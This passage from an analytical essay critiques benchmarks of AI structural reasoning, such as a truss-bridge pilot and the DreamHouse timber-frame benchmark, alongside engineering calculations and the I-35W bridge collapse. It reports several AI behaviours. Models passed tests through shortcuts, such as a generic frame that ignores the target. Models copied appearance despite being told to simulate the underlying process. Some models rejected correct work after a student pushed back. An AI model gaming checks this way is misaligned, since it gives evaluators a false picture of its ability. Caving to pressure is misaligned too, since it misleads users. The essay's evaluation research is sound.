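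By the same formula, the chord force equals the total load, wL, multiplied by one eighth of the span-to-depth ratio. Across the range Test 1 permits, the force varies from 0.875 to 1.375 times the total load. The ratio therefore affects the chord force, but it doesn't indicate the load or the amount of steel available to carry it.

Test 7 allows a wider variation. In a parabolic arch under a uniform load, the horizontal thrust follows the same formula, with the rise in place of the depth. Under the example load, a 60-metre arch would have a thrust of 3,750 kN at the lowest permitted rise and about 940 kN at the highest.

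### Two chords that look the same

Suppose the top chord is a hollow square steel box, 400 millimetres wide on the outside. Its walls are 14 millimetres thick in one version of the bridge and 5 millimetres thick in another. Both versions have the same six numbers that set the geometry, including `chord_width`, and the same three ratios. Their renders are identical because the difference is inside a closed box.

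Stress is force divided by the area of steel that carries it. The thicker box has 400² − 372² = 21,616 square millimetres of steel, and the thinner one has 400² − 390² = 7,900. A force of 3,000 kN causes a stress of 139 megapascals (MPa) in the first and 380 MPa in the second. The common structural steel S355 deforms permanently above its yield strength of 355 MPa.

The thicker chord has a comfortable margin. Multiplying the whole load by 1.75, the factor for traffic, would raise its stress to only 243 MPa. The thinner chord would yield under the ordinary load, even without a safety factor.

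A member in compression can also fail by buckling, and the engineer has to check for this in two ways. The whole member can bow sideways between its joints. Euler's formula gives the force at which a perfectly straight member would do so:

P = π²EI/ℓ²

E is the stiffness of steel, about 210,000 MPa, and ℓ is the length between joints. I, the second moment of area, depends on how much steel there is and how far it lies from the centre of the section. Alternatively, the flat walls of the box can ripple while the member stays straight. For a long plate held along both edges, this begins at a stress of roughly

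σ = 4π²E/(12(1 − ν²)) · (t/b)²

where t is the thickness of the wall, b is its inner width and ν, about 0.3 for steel, measures how much the material narrows when stretched.

| | 14 mm walls | 5 mm walls |
|---|---|---|
| Stress under the example load | 139 MPa | 380 MPa |
| Yield strength | 355 MPa | 355 MPa |
| Force at which the member bows | 19,800 kN | 7,570 kN |
| Stress at which the walls ripple | Above the yield strength | 125 MPa |
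| Ratio of span to depth | 8 | 8 |

Neither chord would bow under 3,000 kN according to Euler's formula, but codes set lower limits because real members are never perfectly straight. The walls of the thinner chord would start to ripple at about a third of the stress they have to bear. Thin plates can often carry more load after they ripple, but the stress in this chord would exceed its yield strength even if the walls stayed flat.

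A better camera would not help a viewer tell these bridges apart, because the box is closed and hides the thickness of its walls. Even if the box were cut open, a 14-millimetre wall would cover less than a fifth of a pixel in the example picture. If the record has a field for wall thickness, the model must have taken the value from the prompt, a default or a guess.

### The same ratios at a larger size

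A structure's size affects its strength too, even when its proportions and materials stay the same. If a designer doubles every dimension of the bridge with the thicker chords, including the thickness of its walls and deck, every ratio stays the same and so does the render.

Each metre of the larger bridge contains four times as much material, so the weight per metre, w, is four times as great. In the formula wL²/(8h), L² also grows fourfold and h doubles. The bridge's own weight therefore causes 4 × 4 / 2 = 8 times as much force in the chord. The chord has only four times as much steel to carry that force, so the stress doubles.

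If 20 of the original 50 kN per metre come from the bridge's own weight, that weight causes a stress of 55.5 MPa on the 60-metre span. The stress is 111 MPa at 120 metres and 222 MPa at 240 metres. At about 384 metres it reaches 355 MPa, and the chord yields even with no traffic. The bridge ten times too large, which would escape notice in a re-render, would span 600 metres and have a stress of 555 MPa from its own weight.

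The stress from traffic, by contrast, does not change if the traffic on each square metre stays the same. The deck is twice as wide, so each metre of span carries twice as much traffic. The force in the chord grows fourfold, but so does the area of steel. A designer therefore can't find the total stress in the larger bridge by multiplying the original total by a single factor, and has to know which loads grow with the structure and how fast.

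### The gusset plates of the I-35W bridge

The calculations so far treat each joint as a point where forces meet. In a large steel truss, flat pieces of steel called gusset plates join the ends of the members and carry the forces between them. An engineer has to check the strength of these plates separately.

On 1 August 2007, the I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed during the evening rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring 145. About 300 metres of its steel truss fell, including most of the span over the Mississippi. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge, Minneapolis, Minnesota, August 1, 2007* (2008) that the probable cause was gusset plates that were too weak because of a design error by the engineering firm Sverdrup & Parcel.

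Neither the state nor the firm's successor could find the original calculations for the plates in the main trusses, so engineers from the Federal Highway Administration redid them. They calculated the stress the design loads would cause in each plate and divided it by the stress the code of the time allowed. A ratio above 1 means the stress exceeds what the code allowed. At three groups of joints, including the one where the collapse began, the ratio for shear (a force that makes parts of the steel slide past each other) was more than 2. The plates there were half an inch thick and provided about half the required resistance.

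A simple ratio test would also have caught the error at the joints where the collapse began. The code required designers to stiffen a plate's unsupported edge if it was longer than 48 times the plate's thickness, or 24 inches for a half-inch plate. The unstiffened edges at these joints measured 30 inches, or 60 times the thickness. Ratio tests can therefore help find weak parts if they include the right dimensions. The pilot's three known tests used only the bridge's overall proportions.

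The bridge opened in 1967 and stood for 40 years despite the error. Renovations during that time thickened the concrete deck by about two inches on average and added other weight. On the day of the collapse, a construction crew had placed equipment, sand and gravel on the deck near the weak joints. The truss was non-load-path-redundant, meaning it had no other way to carry the load if certain main members failed.

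Engineers had calculated the bridge's load capacity more than once after it opened. But federal and state officials generally left gusset plates out of these calculations, and the NTSB named this practice as a contributing cause of the collapse. So even a load calculation, which is far more demanding than a ratio test, can miss a fatal weakness if it covers the members but not their connections.

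Comparing the bridge with its drawings would not have revealed the error either, because the fabricators made the plates to the thickness shown in the plans. Plates an inch thick would have had about twice the resistance, with no change to the span, depth or number of panels.

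## What a pass shows about the model

The engineers who redid the calculations for the I-35W bridge needed structural reasoning to work out how much force reached each gusset plate. A person with this ability can trace a load to the ground, find the force in a member, predict the effect of removing it, and repair a faulty structure. A model could pass the bridge pilot without doing any of these things, but that doesn't settle whether the models in the pilot could do them.

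### Reasoning about a single member

The middle vertical of the 60-metre Pratt truss carries no force, so engineers call it a zero-force member. The deck loads only the bottom joints, so no load acts at the top of this vertical, where it meets two lengths of the top chord. Both lengths are horizontal and can't balance a force in the vertical, so that force must be zero.

Removing the vertical would still be a mistake. The top chord carries 3,000 kN of compression here, and the vertical stops the joint from moving up or down. In an idealized truss, whose members turn freely at the joints, the chord would then fold at this point. In many real bridges the chord runs through the joint in one piece, so it would become one 15-metre strut instead of two 7.5-metre struts. By Euler's formula, doubling the length would cut the thicker chord's buckling force to a quarter, from 19,800 kN to 4,950 kN.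 An engineer who found the vertical missing could put it back or fit a stiffer chord.

Someone can recognise a type of bridge, measure it and recall the rules for it without being able to work out the forces in it. For example, many people who recognise a Pratt truss know that its diagonals are in tension, which is true when the truss rests on supports at its ends. If a construction crew instead props it on a tower under the middle, with both ends hanging free, each half sticks out from the tower like a bracket. This puts the diagonals in compression and the top chord in tension. The type of truss, its measurements and its ratios haven't changed, so anyone relying on them would get the forces backwards.

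### The argument from the pilot

In their account of the pilot, Yang and colleagues argue that the models did not reason about structure. Their premises are that a model can pass the tests by measuring the picture and that the models did pass them that way.

The geometry shows that measurement is enough to pass the three ratio tests and match the bridge's proportions. Even a fixed answer passes the ratio tests. The other 23 tests may require more than measurement.

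The claim that the models actually took measurements is an inference from the task. Yang and colleagues write that "closer inspection" revealed the shortcut, but they describe inspecting only the render script and the tests.

The models could instead have reproduced typical proportions from their training. If every target bridge passed Test 1, the ratios of span to depth were all between 7 and 11, and a model might have used 9 for every bridge. The visual match makes this less likely, because in the example picture a truss with a ratio of 7 is 114 pixels high and one with a ratio of 9 is 89. If the bridges varied across the permitted range and the renders were indistinguishable, the models must have taken the height from the picture. Typical proportions could have been enough if the generator used only a few standard designs.

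A model could also have reasoned about loads and then filled in the same six numbers. None of those numbers is a force, so they would look the same whether the model reasoned about loads or only measured the picture. A model that measured may still be able to reason about structure, since an engineer who had to copy a bridge from a picture would measure it too.

Yang and colleagues conclude in their appendix that the task required no reasoning about connections or load paths. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't support their main-text description of the models as "bypassing structural understanding entirely", which is a claim about what the models did.

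Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a pass should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model can reason about structure. If models with this ability pass with probability a, and models without it pass with probability b, the probability after a pass is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the probability that a model has the ability, p, is 30% before the check. If every model passes, with or without the ability, a and b are both 1 and the probability is still 30% after a pass. If a is still 1 but only one in ten models without the ability passes, b is 0.1 and the probability rises to 81%.

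To the extent that measuring is enough to pass the pilot, a pass gives no evidence about whether a model can reason about structure. A pass would be evidence of inability only if models that can reason about structure passed less often than models that can't. That evidence has to come from models failing tasks that need structural reasoning.

### Thirteen models on 200 trusses

Textbook statics problems are tasks of this kind. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad et al., 2026) tested thirteen VLMs on 200 problems about flat trusses, each with a written description and a drawing. In 84 problems, the model had to work from joint to joint. Another 59 required the method of sections, which means cutting the truss in two on paper and balancing the forces on one part. In the rest, the model had to find the zero-force members (31 problems) or an unknown load or dimension (26).

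The researchers solved each problem in two independent ways, once with the algebra a student would use and once with a general numerical method. They kept a problem only if the solutions agreed and a person had checked it. A model's answer counted as correct only if every requested quantity was right, with numbers within 1%.

GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of the problems, and six of the thirteen models solved more than 90%. The lowest score was 64.5%, for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models couldn't have scored this well by repeating a fixed answer, because the forces differ from truss to truss. These results contradict the claim that VLMs can't reason about structure at all.

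Memorization doesn't explain the scores well either. Of the 200 problems, 98 came from textbooks and may have been in the models' training data, but the team wrote the other 102. The median model scored only 1.8 percentage points higher on the textbook problems, and Claude Opus 5 did better on the team's own. A model that has learned the method of joints from textbooks and applies it to a new truss is doing what an engineering student does.

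The models' ability still varied by problem. All thirteen found the force in one member of a particular truss, but only seven found the complete set of zero-force members in another, where missing one member made the whole answer wrong. Apostolakis and colleagues picked these two problems to illustrate the range of difficulty, so seven out of thirteen isn't a typical result for zero-force problems.

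The team then tested whether models could judge a student's solution. In one version, the student reversed the signs in the first step and asked, "Is my work correct?" Nearly all the models found nearly all of these errors. But always answering "wrong, at step 1" would have scored 100%, because the error was always in that step. In another version, the solution was correct, but the student insisted that it was wrong, that the professor disagreed with it, and that it didn't match the answer key.

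| Model | Problems solved | Correct solutions confirmed despite the student's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions to problems it had solved. That may reflect a tendency to agree with the student more than a weakness in statics. The researchers did not ask a neutral question about correct work, so they can't separate the two explanations.

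Small differences between models mean little here because each model had one attempt per problem, and the researchers could not give all of them the same reasoning settings. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 solved fewer problems than Claude Opus 5 but ran at a different setting.

The scores also don't show how well the models read trusses from pictures, because the written description sometimes made the drawing unnecessary. In the published example, the description specifies a triangular truss with three equal sides, supported at its two lower corners and carrying 50 kN at the top. A solver can calculate the compression in each sloping member, 50 / (2 sin 60°) or about 28.9 kN, without the drawing.

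TrussTutor-Bench mostly tests whether a model can find forces when given the loads. Its four kinds of problem don't include repairing a faulty truss or predicting the effect of removing a member. The researchers also didn't test any of the three models from the main DreamHouse experiments. The models in the pilot may have been weaker at statics than these thirteen, but nothing in the pilot suggests they were.

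### Lower scores on broader engineering tests

VLMs do much worse when they have to combine evidence from several engineering figures. *MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,212 short-answer questions based on figures from research papers in architecture and civil engineering. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 51.7% correctly, compared with 94.6% for a panel of architects and engineers. The gap was narrower on the structural engineering questions (58.4% against 89.3%).

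Du and colleagues sorted every wrong answer by its cause. In the largest group, 35.8%, the model read each quantity correctly but combined them wrongly, for instance by leaving out a term. In another 21.7%, it applied the wrong engineering principle. It misread the figure in 20.3%, and in 14.5% it identified the right quantity but got its value or sign wrong. In one example, a model read a force of −142 kN as +138 kN, confusing tension with compression. The bridge pilot tested almost none of the skills needed to avoid the two most common kinds of error, since a model that had read the picture correctly had little left to do.

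The overall scores probably understate what current models can do. The researchers discarded any question that a solver model, without extended reasoning, answered correctly in at least five of eight attempts, so the remaining questions are hard for models. They also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have cut some reasoning short. Apostolakis and colleagues allowed at least 20,000 tokens for each model whose limit they list.

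Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report an even lower score in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*. They gave models text descriptions of ten irregular building frames, including the loads and member properties, but no images. For each frame, the models had to write an input file for SAP2000, a commercial program that calculates forces. A file counted as correct if the program's results at selected points were within 1% of those from a structural model the researchers had built by hand. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0% on all ten frames in every trial.

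Much of the trouble was with the file format. SAP2000 could open only 4% of GPT-5.4's files and 47% of Gemini's. The researchers also built a system that divides the work among several smaller language models and gives them templates for the SAP2000 commands, and it averaged 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced a correct file, although it solved 92.0% of the flat trusses.

Some errors concerned the structure itself. GPT-5.4 once extended an open atrium across all five bays of a building instead of three, and Gemini left out many of the horizontal girders. Keeping track of which members meet is part of structural reasoning, and both models did it unreliably in a large frame. Neither model had to calculate forces, because SAP2000 would have done that.

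*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides little evidence on whether VLMs understand load paths, although one of its categories is called "image-based structural understanding". It tested 17 VLMs, from 2025 or earlier, on 972 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest both overall (71.1%) and in that category (60.5%), but the category's questions are about inspection, such as how much damage is visible, what a component is made of and where the damage lies.

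The lowest scores were for "ordinal reasoning", where no model got more than 37.8%. These questions use tables of records about disasters and risks. The model has to guess from four labelled examples what the labels measure, such as earthquake depth or financial loss, and then pick the highest and lowest of some new records. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 26.7% to 46.7% when Yuan and colleagues gave it formulas and hints about the labels, along with web search results. A low score on this task isn't evidence about whether a model can find the force in a truss.

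These studies suggest that the best models can reason well about small, fully described structures, but reason less reliably when a structure has many members or the evidence is spread over several figures.

### The case that rebuilding shows understanding

Some researchers would object that the pilot's models had already shown understanding by rebuilding the bridge. *IR3D-Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) begins with a line from the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." A program has to specify how many objects there are, how big each one is and where it stands, details that a caption can leave vague, so any mistake can show up in the render.

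Eppel (2026) argues in *Coding the Visual World* that a model must understand how the process behind a picture works to be able to simulate it. In his view, choosing which parts to simulate in detail and which to approximate also takes knowledge of the whole system.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of three to ten simple solids, such as cubes and spheres. They told the models where the camera was and asked for a list of objects, from which a program rebuilt the scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always got the number of objects right and described their shapes and materials nearly perfectly. But it got only 55% of the spatial relations right, such as which object was behind which, and the outlines of its objects had an average overlap (IoU) of just 0.11 with the true ones. The test was demanding because a model couldn't score well on layout just by naming the objects. The models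 date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Eppel's method, Im2Sim, starts from a photograph of something like clouds, waves or a city. The VLM identifies the process that formed the pattern and writes code to simulate it. A judge then sees the photograph and ten generated images, and picks the one that matches best. In the original tests, reported in *SciTextures* (Eppel and Strugatski, 2025), human judges picked the image made from GPT-5's code 82% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

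Some of the programs did contain real physics. For sunlight on rippling water, GPT-5 modeled the surface with simple sine waves and applied Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it enters water. For an eroded dune, a model simulated rainfall, flowing water, erosion and the settling of sediment.

In about half of the cases involving physical patterns, the models ignored the instruction to simulate the underlying process and copied the pattern's appearance instead. GPT-5 drew the grainy surface of the sun as a mosaic of irregular cells, without simulating the hot gas that rises and sinks there. Eppel reports that copying often matched the photograph more closely than simulating did, because it gave the model more control over the image. He calls this a form of "cheating" and a major limitation of the method. The bridge pilot's visual check had a similar problem, since it rewarded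 a good copy whether or not the model understood how the bridge worked.

In another test, Eppel and Strugatski tried to separate knowledge of the process from knowledge of its appearance. They gave models code and asked which of ten sets of images it had produced. GPT-5 was right 50% of the time, or 58% if the code included explanatory comments. The models' explanations suggested that they mostly worked out what the code's output would look like and searched for images with those features. The researchers then had one model describe the process behind an image in words, and another match that description to the code without seeing the image. GPT-5's score fell to 38%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. So the models could infer something about the process, but less than the original scores implied.

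If a program has to get some feature of an object right to reproduce its picture, then reproducing the picture is good evidence that the model understands that feature. In the scenes of simple solids, the feature is the layout, and a program with the wrong layout draws the wrong picture. The same is true of a tiled floor or a staircase, if the question is only how the visible pieces fit together. It isn't true of the sun's surface, because a program can draw the grains without simulating the gas.

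For a truss, the argument holds for the connections but not for the forces. To list every visible joint and member itself, a model would have to work out which members meet, which is one part of structural reasoning. In the pilot, the generator did this for the model. The forces barely change the picture. Even if traffic made the example bridge sag by 75 millimetres, the most the common American limit allows, its middle would move down by one pixel.

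## Timber frames and structure the image does not show

A picture of a truss at least shows which members meet. In a finished house, boards, plaster and roofing cover the frame, so a viewer can't see which of its members meet. Yang and colleagues call a bridge "exoskeletal" because its structural members are also its exterior, and a house "endoskeletal" because cladding hides its frame.

They argue for switching to houses because many different frames can produce the same exterior. American builders usually place studs, the uprights in a wall, either 406 or 610 millimetres apart (16 or 24 inches). Once the boards are on, nobody can tell the spacing from the street. A joist, one of the parallel beams that hold up a floor, can stop just short of its support without any sign outside. The argument is sound for real houses, since some of the frames that fit an exterior are dangerous and no calculation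 from the picture can identify the right one.

Their claim that a wall half a metre out of place looks nearly identical from outside holds only for a wall inside the house. In a front view of a house 10 metres wide, a side wall that far off would move by about 20 pixels.

### What the models had to build

Each house in DreamHouse starts as a short list of settings: footprint dimensions, number of storeys, roof pitch and overhang depth. A program, with some human involvement, turns these settings into a complete frame, placing every sill, joist, stud and rafter (a sloping roof timber). Yang and colleagues removed the frames that failed their structural tests and kept 26,543, in 13 styles including A-frames, barns and courtyard houses. The frames have 673 members on average, and the largest has 1,548.

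The model sees the target from the front, back, left, right and one corner. In the frame condition, the pictures show bare timber. In the facade condition, they show the finished exterior, and the model has to work out a frame that could stand behind it. In both conditions, the model writes a plan and then Python code that places the members in Blender. In the bridge pilot, it filled in a short record instead.

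The researchers compared three procedures:

- **Planner-Atomic**: the model writes one script for the whole house, and a program tests the finished frame.
- **Planner-Reactive**: the model writes one script divided into phases, and the program checks the frame after each phase. If a phase fails, the model rewrites the whole script.
- **Planner-Managed**: the model builds the foundation, floors, walls and roof one phase at a time. If a phase fails, the model rewrites only that phase.

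When a frame fails a test, the program returns feedback to the model on which test it failed and by how much, for example that two supports are 7 metres apart when the limit is 3. Planner-Atomic is the closest to a one-shot test, but it allows up to five retries with this feedback.

### Ten tests, eight conditions

The structural checks ask for much more than the bridge pilot's three known ratio tests did.

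| Test | A frame passes if |
|---|---|
| 1. Load path | a chain of touching members links every member to the ground |
| 2. Span limits | no joist or rafter is more than 3% longer than the code's tables allow |
| 3. Spacing | joists stand 406 or 610 mm apart, give or take 50 mm |
| 4. Timber sizes | every cross-section is close to a standard size |
| 5. Deflection | no joist sags by more than 1.08 times 1/360 of its span |
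| 6. Roof coverage | rafters cover at least 70% of the floor area |
| 7. Gaps | rafters leave no more than 20% of the floor area uncovered |
| 8. Cantilevers | each raised sill has at least two supports nearby, with gaps of at most 3 m |
| 9. Stability | the share of members linked to the ground is 100% |
| 10. Dual-end connection | every rafter and stud touches another member near its top and near its bottom |

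The code is the International Residential Code, a model building code for houses.

For the load-path test, the program encloses each member in a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Two members count as touching if the gap between their boxes is at most 5 centimetres in every direction. The program then gives each member v a value:

σ(v) = 1 if v comes within 10 cm of the ground or touches a member whose value is 1, and σ(v) = 0 otherwise.

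It repeats this step until no value changes, and the frame passes if σ(v) = 1 for every member. The rule catches floating timbers that a visual-similarity check would miss. But because it traces contact and ignores force, an upper storey that touched the one below at a single stud would pass, although the storey's weight would crush the stud.

The boxes also cause problems with sloping members. A rafter that rises 2.5 metres over a horizontal distance of 4 metres gets a box 4 metres long and 2.5 metres high. A short timber floating in the same vertical plane, a metre below the middle of the rafter, lies inside that box and so counts as touching the rafter.

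The deflection test uses the standard formula for a beam under a uniform load:

δ = 5wL⁴/(384EI), with I = bh³/12

Here L is the joist's span, b its width and h its depth. Yang and colleagues fix the load w at 1,900 newtons per metre and the stiffness E at 12 gigapascals for every joist. With these values fixed, the formula reduces to a limit on dimensions:

(L/h)³ ≤ 0.003 · 384Eb/(60w)

For a joist 38 millimetres wide, the right-hand side is about 4,608, so the test passes any joist whose span is at most 16.6 times its depth. A joist 235 millimetres deep passes at spans of up to 3.9 metres. Although the formula comes from physics, the check amounts to a fixed limit on the ratio of span to depth for each standard width of timber. It also uses the same load however far apart the joists are, although in a real house halving the distance between them roughly halves the load on each.

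The span test looks up each joist or rafter in the code's tables. It halves a rafter's span if the roof has purlins, horizontal timbers that support the rafters partway up. The printed rule doesn't require the purlins to be halfway along the rafters or to rest on anything, though other tests would catch some unsupported purlins.

The dual-end test checks whether another member lies within 10 centimetres of the bottom fifth and the top fifth of each stud and rafter. This is a useful check on connections because a stud with a free end can swing or drop under load. But with this tolerance, a stud can stop several centimetres short of the timber it should stand on and still pass. None of the ten tests applies wind or any other sideways force.

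By the printed definitions, tests 1 and 9 are the same condition. Test 9 divides the number of grounded members by the total and requires a result of at least 1, which is possible only if every member is grounded. Yang and colleagues describe it as "strictly stronger" than test 1, but it can't be. Test 7 also makes test 6 redundant, because a roof that leaves at most 20% of the floor uncovered covers at least 80%. The suite therefore has eight separate conditions at most. (The caption of the main results table gives the number of tests as 16.)

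The duplication affects the error analysis. Yang and colleagues report that failures under Planner-Managed centre on load path and stability, which tend to fail together. If the program follows the printed definitions, the two always fail together, so the pattern is one kind of error counted twice.

### What the pixel score rewards

The visual-similarity check compares pictures of the model's frame and the target frame from the five viewpoints. For each view, the score is

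S = 1 − 10 · MSE

where MSE (mean squared error) is the pixel error, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The average covers only pixels that belong to at least one of the two frames, so empty background can't raise the score. Any result below zero counts as zero. The passing mark is 0.6, which allows an MSE of 0.04.

This test is severe for thin timber. The pictures are 512 pixels wide. If the house is 10 metres wide and deep and 6 metres high, and Blender's virtual camera has its default sensor, a 38-millimetre stud in the front wall is about 1.5 pixels wide. If a model places the stud 4 centimetres to one side, the stud does not overlap its correct position at all.

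Suppose a frame consists of members of equal size that don't cover one another, and that timber differs from the background by half the brightness range. Each mismatched pixel then adds a squared difference of 0.25, so the view fails if more than 16% of the pixels are mismatched. A misplaced member creates mismatched pixels both where it is and where it should be. The view therefore fails once about 9% of the members are off by their own width, and its score falls to zero when 25% are.

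Once a part no longer overlaps its correct position, the size of the error hardly matters. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a study of measures that compare outlines in images, shows this with rectangles 116 pixels high and 3 wide. Shifting a rectangle by 3 pixels reduced its overlap with the original to zero, and shifting it by 6 gave the same counts of right and wrong pixels. DreamHouse can likewise penalize a stud equally whether it is 5 or 20 centimetres out of place.

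A model could make such errors even by following the prompt, which suggests placing studs 0.4 metres apart. If the target's studs are 406 millimetres apart, the mismatch grows by 6 millimetres with each stud. After seven spaces, less than 3 metres along the wall, corresponding studs no longer overlap.

Yang and colleagues combine the structural and visual checks in a joint pass rate, the share of houses that pass all the structural tests and score at least 0.6 on visual similarity. In the main text, the average over the five views has to exceed 0.6, but the appendix uses a stricter rule under which every view has to reach it. They chose the threshold after seeing results. In the appendix, they explain that any higher threshold would bring the joint pass rate close to zero for all the models, and they call 0.6 "the most demanding threshold that keeps the benchmark informative".

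In a supplementary run of Qwen3.5-397B, the open-weight model that built the nearly flat house, the visual pass rate was 15.4% with a pass mark of 0.3, 10.1% with 0.4 and 1.6% with 0.6. A low joint pass rate in DreamHouse is therefore partly a result of the pass mark the researchers chose.

### How three models from late 2025 scored

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 1,200 houses for each combination of model, procedure and condition.

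| Model and procedure | Structural pass, frame visible | Structural pass, frame hidden | Joint pass, frame visible | Joint pass, frame hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Atomic | 79.2% | 63.7% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5, Reactive | 30.2% | 24.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5, Managed | 33.3% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Atomic | 71.6% | 77.9% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Reactive | 42.8% | 49.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
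| Claude Opus 4.5, Managed | 71.3% | 73.7% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Atomic | 45.4% | 53.9% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Reactive | 50.7% | 37.6% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Managed | 78.5% | 73.7% | 4.3% | 2.6% |

The best joint pass rate in these experiments was 7.1%, or about 85 of 1,200 houses. This rate is a poor measure of structural soundness, because Claude built a sound frame for 71.6% of the same houses, and nine in ten of those frames failed only on appearance. For GPT-5 under Planner-Atomic, more than 95% of the sound frames failed only on appearance. Although the benchmark was meant to avoid relying on appearance, its headline figure depends mostly on matching pixels.

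Structural pass rates in DreamHouse also depended heavily on the building procedure. When the models had to build in phases, GPT-5's rate fell from 79.2% to 33.3%, while Gemini's rose from 45.4% to 78.5%. The pass rate therefore reflects how well a model performs under a particular procedure, as well as its knowledge of frames. It also depends on whether the model can write usable code. Almost 80% of Qwen3.5-397B's attempts produced nothing that Blender could render.

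In another experiment with the frames visible, the researchers compared the model's render with the target after each phase of Planner-Managed and gave the model the result. Claude's joint pass rate rose from 3.1% to 9.4%, and Gemini's doubled to 8.9%. GPT-5's stayed below 1%.

All three models are now about a year old, and no DreamHouse results for newer frontier models have turned up. As of May 2026, the only models added to the results table on Yang and colleagues' project page were open-weight Qwen models. The best of them, Qwen3.5-397B, had a joint pass rate of 1.6%.

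In a related test of newer models, *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to build 200 objects, such as a wheelchair, from a name and a reference picture. The agents could use ready-made parts or create their own. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.0 for connecting the parts, 86.7 for stability and 74.9 for resembling the reference. These scores suggest that it would do better on DreamHouse than the 2025 models did, but they don't show that it could place 673 timbers correctly, because the *LMBuild* objects had fewer than eight parts on average.

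Making the objects work was much harder. Liu and colleagues simulated the objects' operation, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 22.1. When the prompt specified what the object had to do, operation scores rose by 12 points on average. The agents were better at carrying out stated requirements than at inferring them from the object.

### A sound frame that ignores the picture

Yang and colleagues write that timber framing "forecloses" the shortcut in the bridge pilot. Yet they report that models often passed the structural tests with "a generic, physically safe assembly that ignores visual conditioning entirely". The test definitions fully allow this second shortcut.

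None of the ten tests compares the model's frame with the target. Even the roof-coverage test measures the model's rafters against the model's own floor. All 26,543 frames in the collection have passed the tests, so a solver could submit the same one for every house and score 100% on structure. The program also checks that the model's written plan repeats the correct lot size, but the solver could copy that from the prompt. The blind baseline for the structural half of the benchmark is therefore 100%, as it was for the bridge pilot's three known ratio tests.

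A model can pass the tests without having memorised a frame. It can set posts less than 3 metres apart, span the gaps with deep joists at standard spacing, stand studs between horizontal plates and cover the whole floor with rafters. The tests don't limit the amount of timber, so extra supports are not penalised. The models Zhao and colleagues tested on bridge building also tended to overbuild when they could. Gemini 3 Flash's working bridges under the generous budget cost 1.4 times the strict limit on average, and its success rate dropped sharply when that limit applied.

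How often the DreamHouse models took this route is less certain, because Yang and colleagues don't count the generic frames. A low pixel score isn't enough to identify one, since a careful copy with slightly misplaced studs could score just as badly. A more forgiving measure in the same study gives better evidence. It combines three scores:

T = 0.3C + 0.4M + 0.3V

C compares the number of members of each type in the two frames, M is the share of members within 30 centimetres of their proper place, and V is volume overlap. A frame with the right number of every type of member would score at least 0.3 overall, even if every member were in the wrong place. With the frame visible under Planner-Atomic, Claude's sound frames averaged 0.164 overall and GPT-5's averaged 0.143, so their average scores for C were at most 0.55 and 0.48.

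So the typical sound frame had the wrong number of members, not just dimensions that were off by a few centimetres. That fits the account of a generic frame, but a model could also produce such a frame by copying the target and mistakenly adding or omitting members.

The facade condition also supports the account. Under Planner-Atomic, Claude and Gemini built sound frames more often when they couldn't see the target's frame, by 6.3 and 8.5 percentage points. With 1,200 houses in each condition, these differences are too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemini uses knowledge of architecture to infer the hidden structure. A simpler explanation is that both models had less to copy and fell back on a standard frame, which is more likely to pass the tests. GPT-5 did worse in the same condition, so neither explanation covers all three models.

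Yang and colleagues cite the 7.1% joint pass rate as proof that hiding the frame closed the shortcut, but that figure comes from the frame condition, where the timber was in full view. Hiding the frame reduced Claude's rate only to 6.4%, or about eight houses fewer, and Gemini's rose slightly. Differences that small could easily be chance. The cladding was therefore not the main reason DreamHouse was so much harder than the bridges.

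The more likely cause is that the models had to place the members themselves. In the pilot, a generator placed them from a few numbers. DreamHouse has the same kind of generator, and the prompt supplies much of what it needs, including the lot's exact width and depth, the number of storeys, the roof type, a typical storey height of 2.7 metres, and typical spacings for studs, joists and rafters. For a plain rectangular house, the main remaining settings are the roof pitch and overhang depth, which a viewer can measure from outside.

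If the models had filled in those settings and left the rest to the generator, they would probably have done about as well as they did with the bridges. Many different frames could have the same exterior, but this generator may produce only one of them. For simple houses in the collection, it could therefore be possible to infer the frame from the exterior.

In DreamHouse, measuring a few lengths, the easiest route in the pilot, is no longer enough to produce a frame. DreamHouse also exposes mistakes that the bridge record would have hidden. In an A-frame house, the sloping roof reaches down to the floor and serves as the walls. In one published example, GPT-5 did not account for this and kept adding ordinary wall studs around the edge until it ran out of attempts. Claude built a sound inner frame for the same house and then laid the rafters over it. In another example, Gemini turned the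 ridge of an A-frame by 90 degrees, so every rafter ran the wrong way and the roof did not cover the floor.

### Whether looks and soundness are independent

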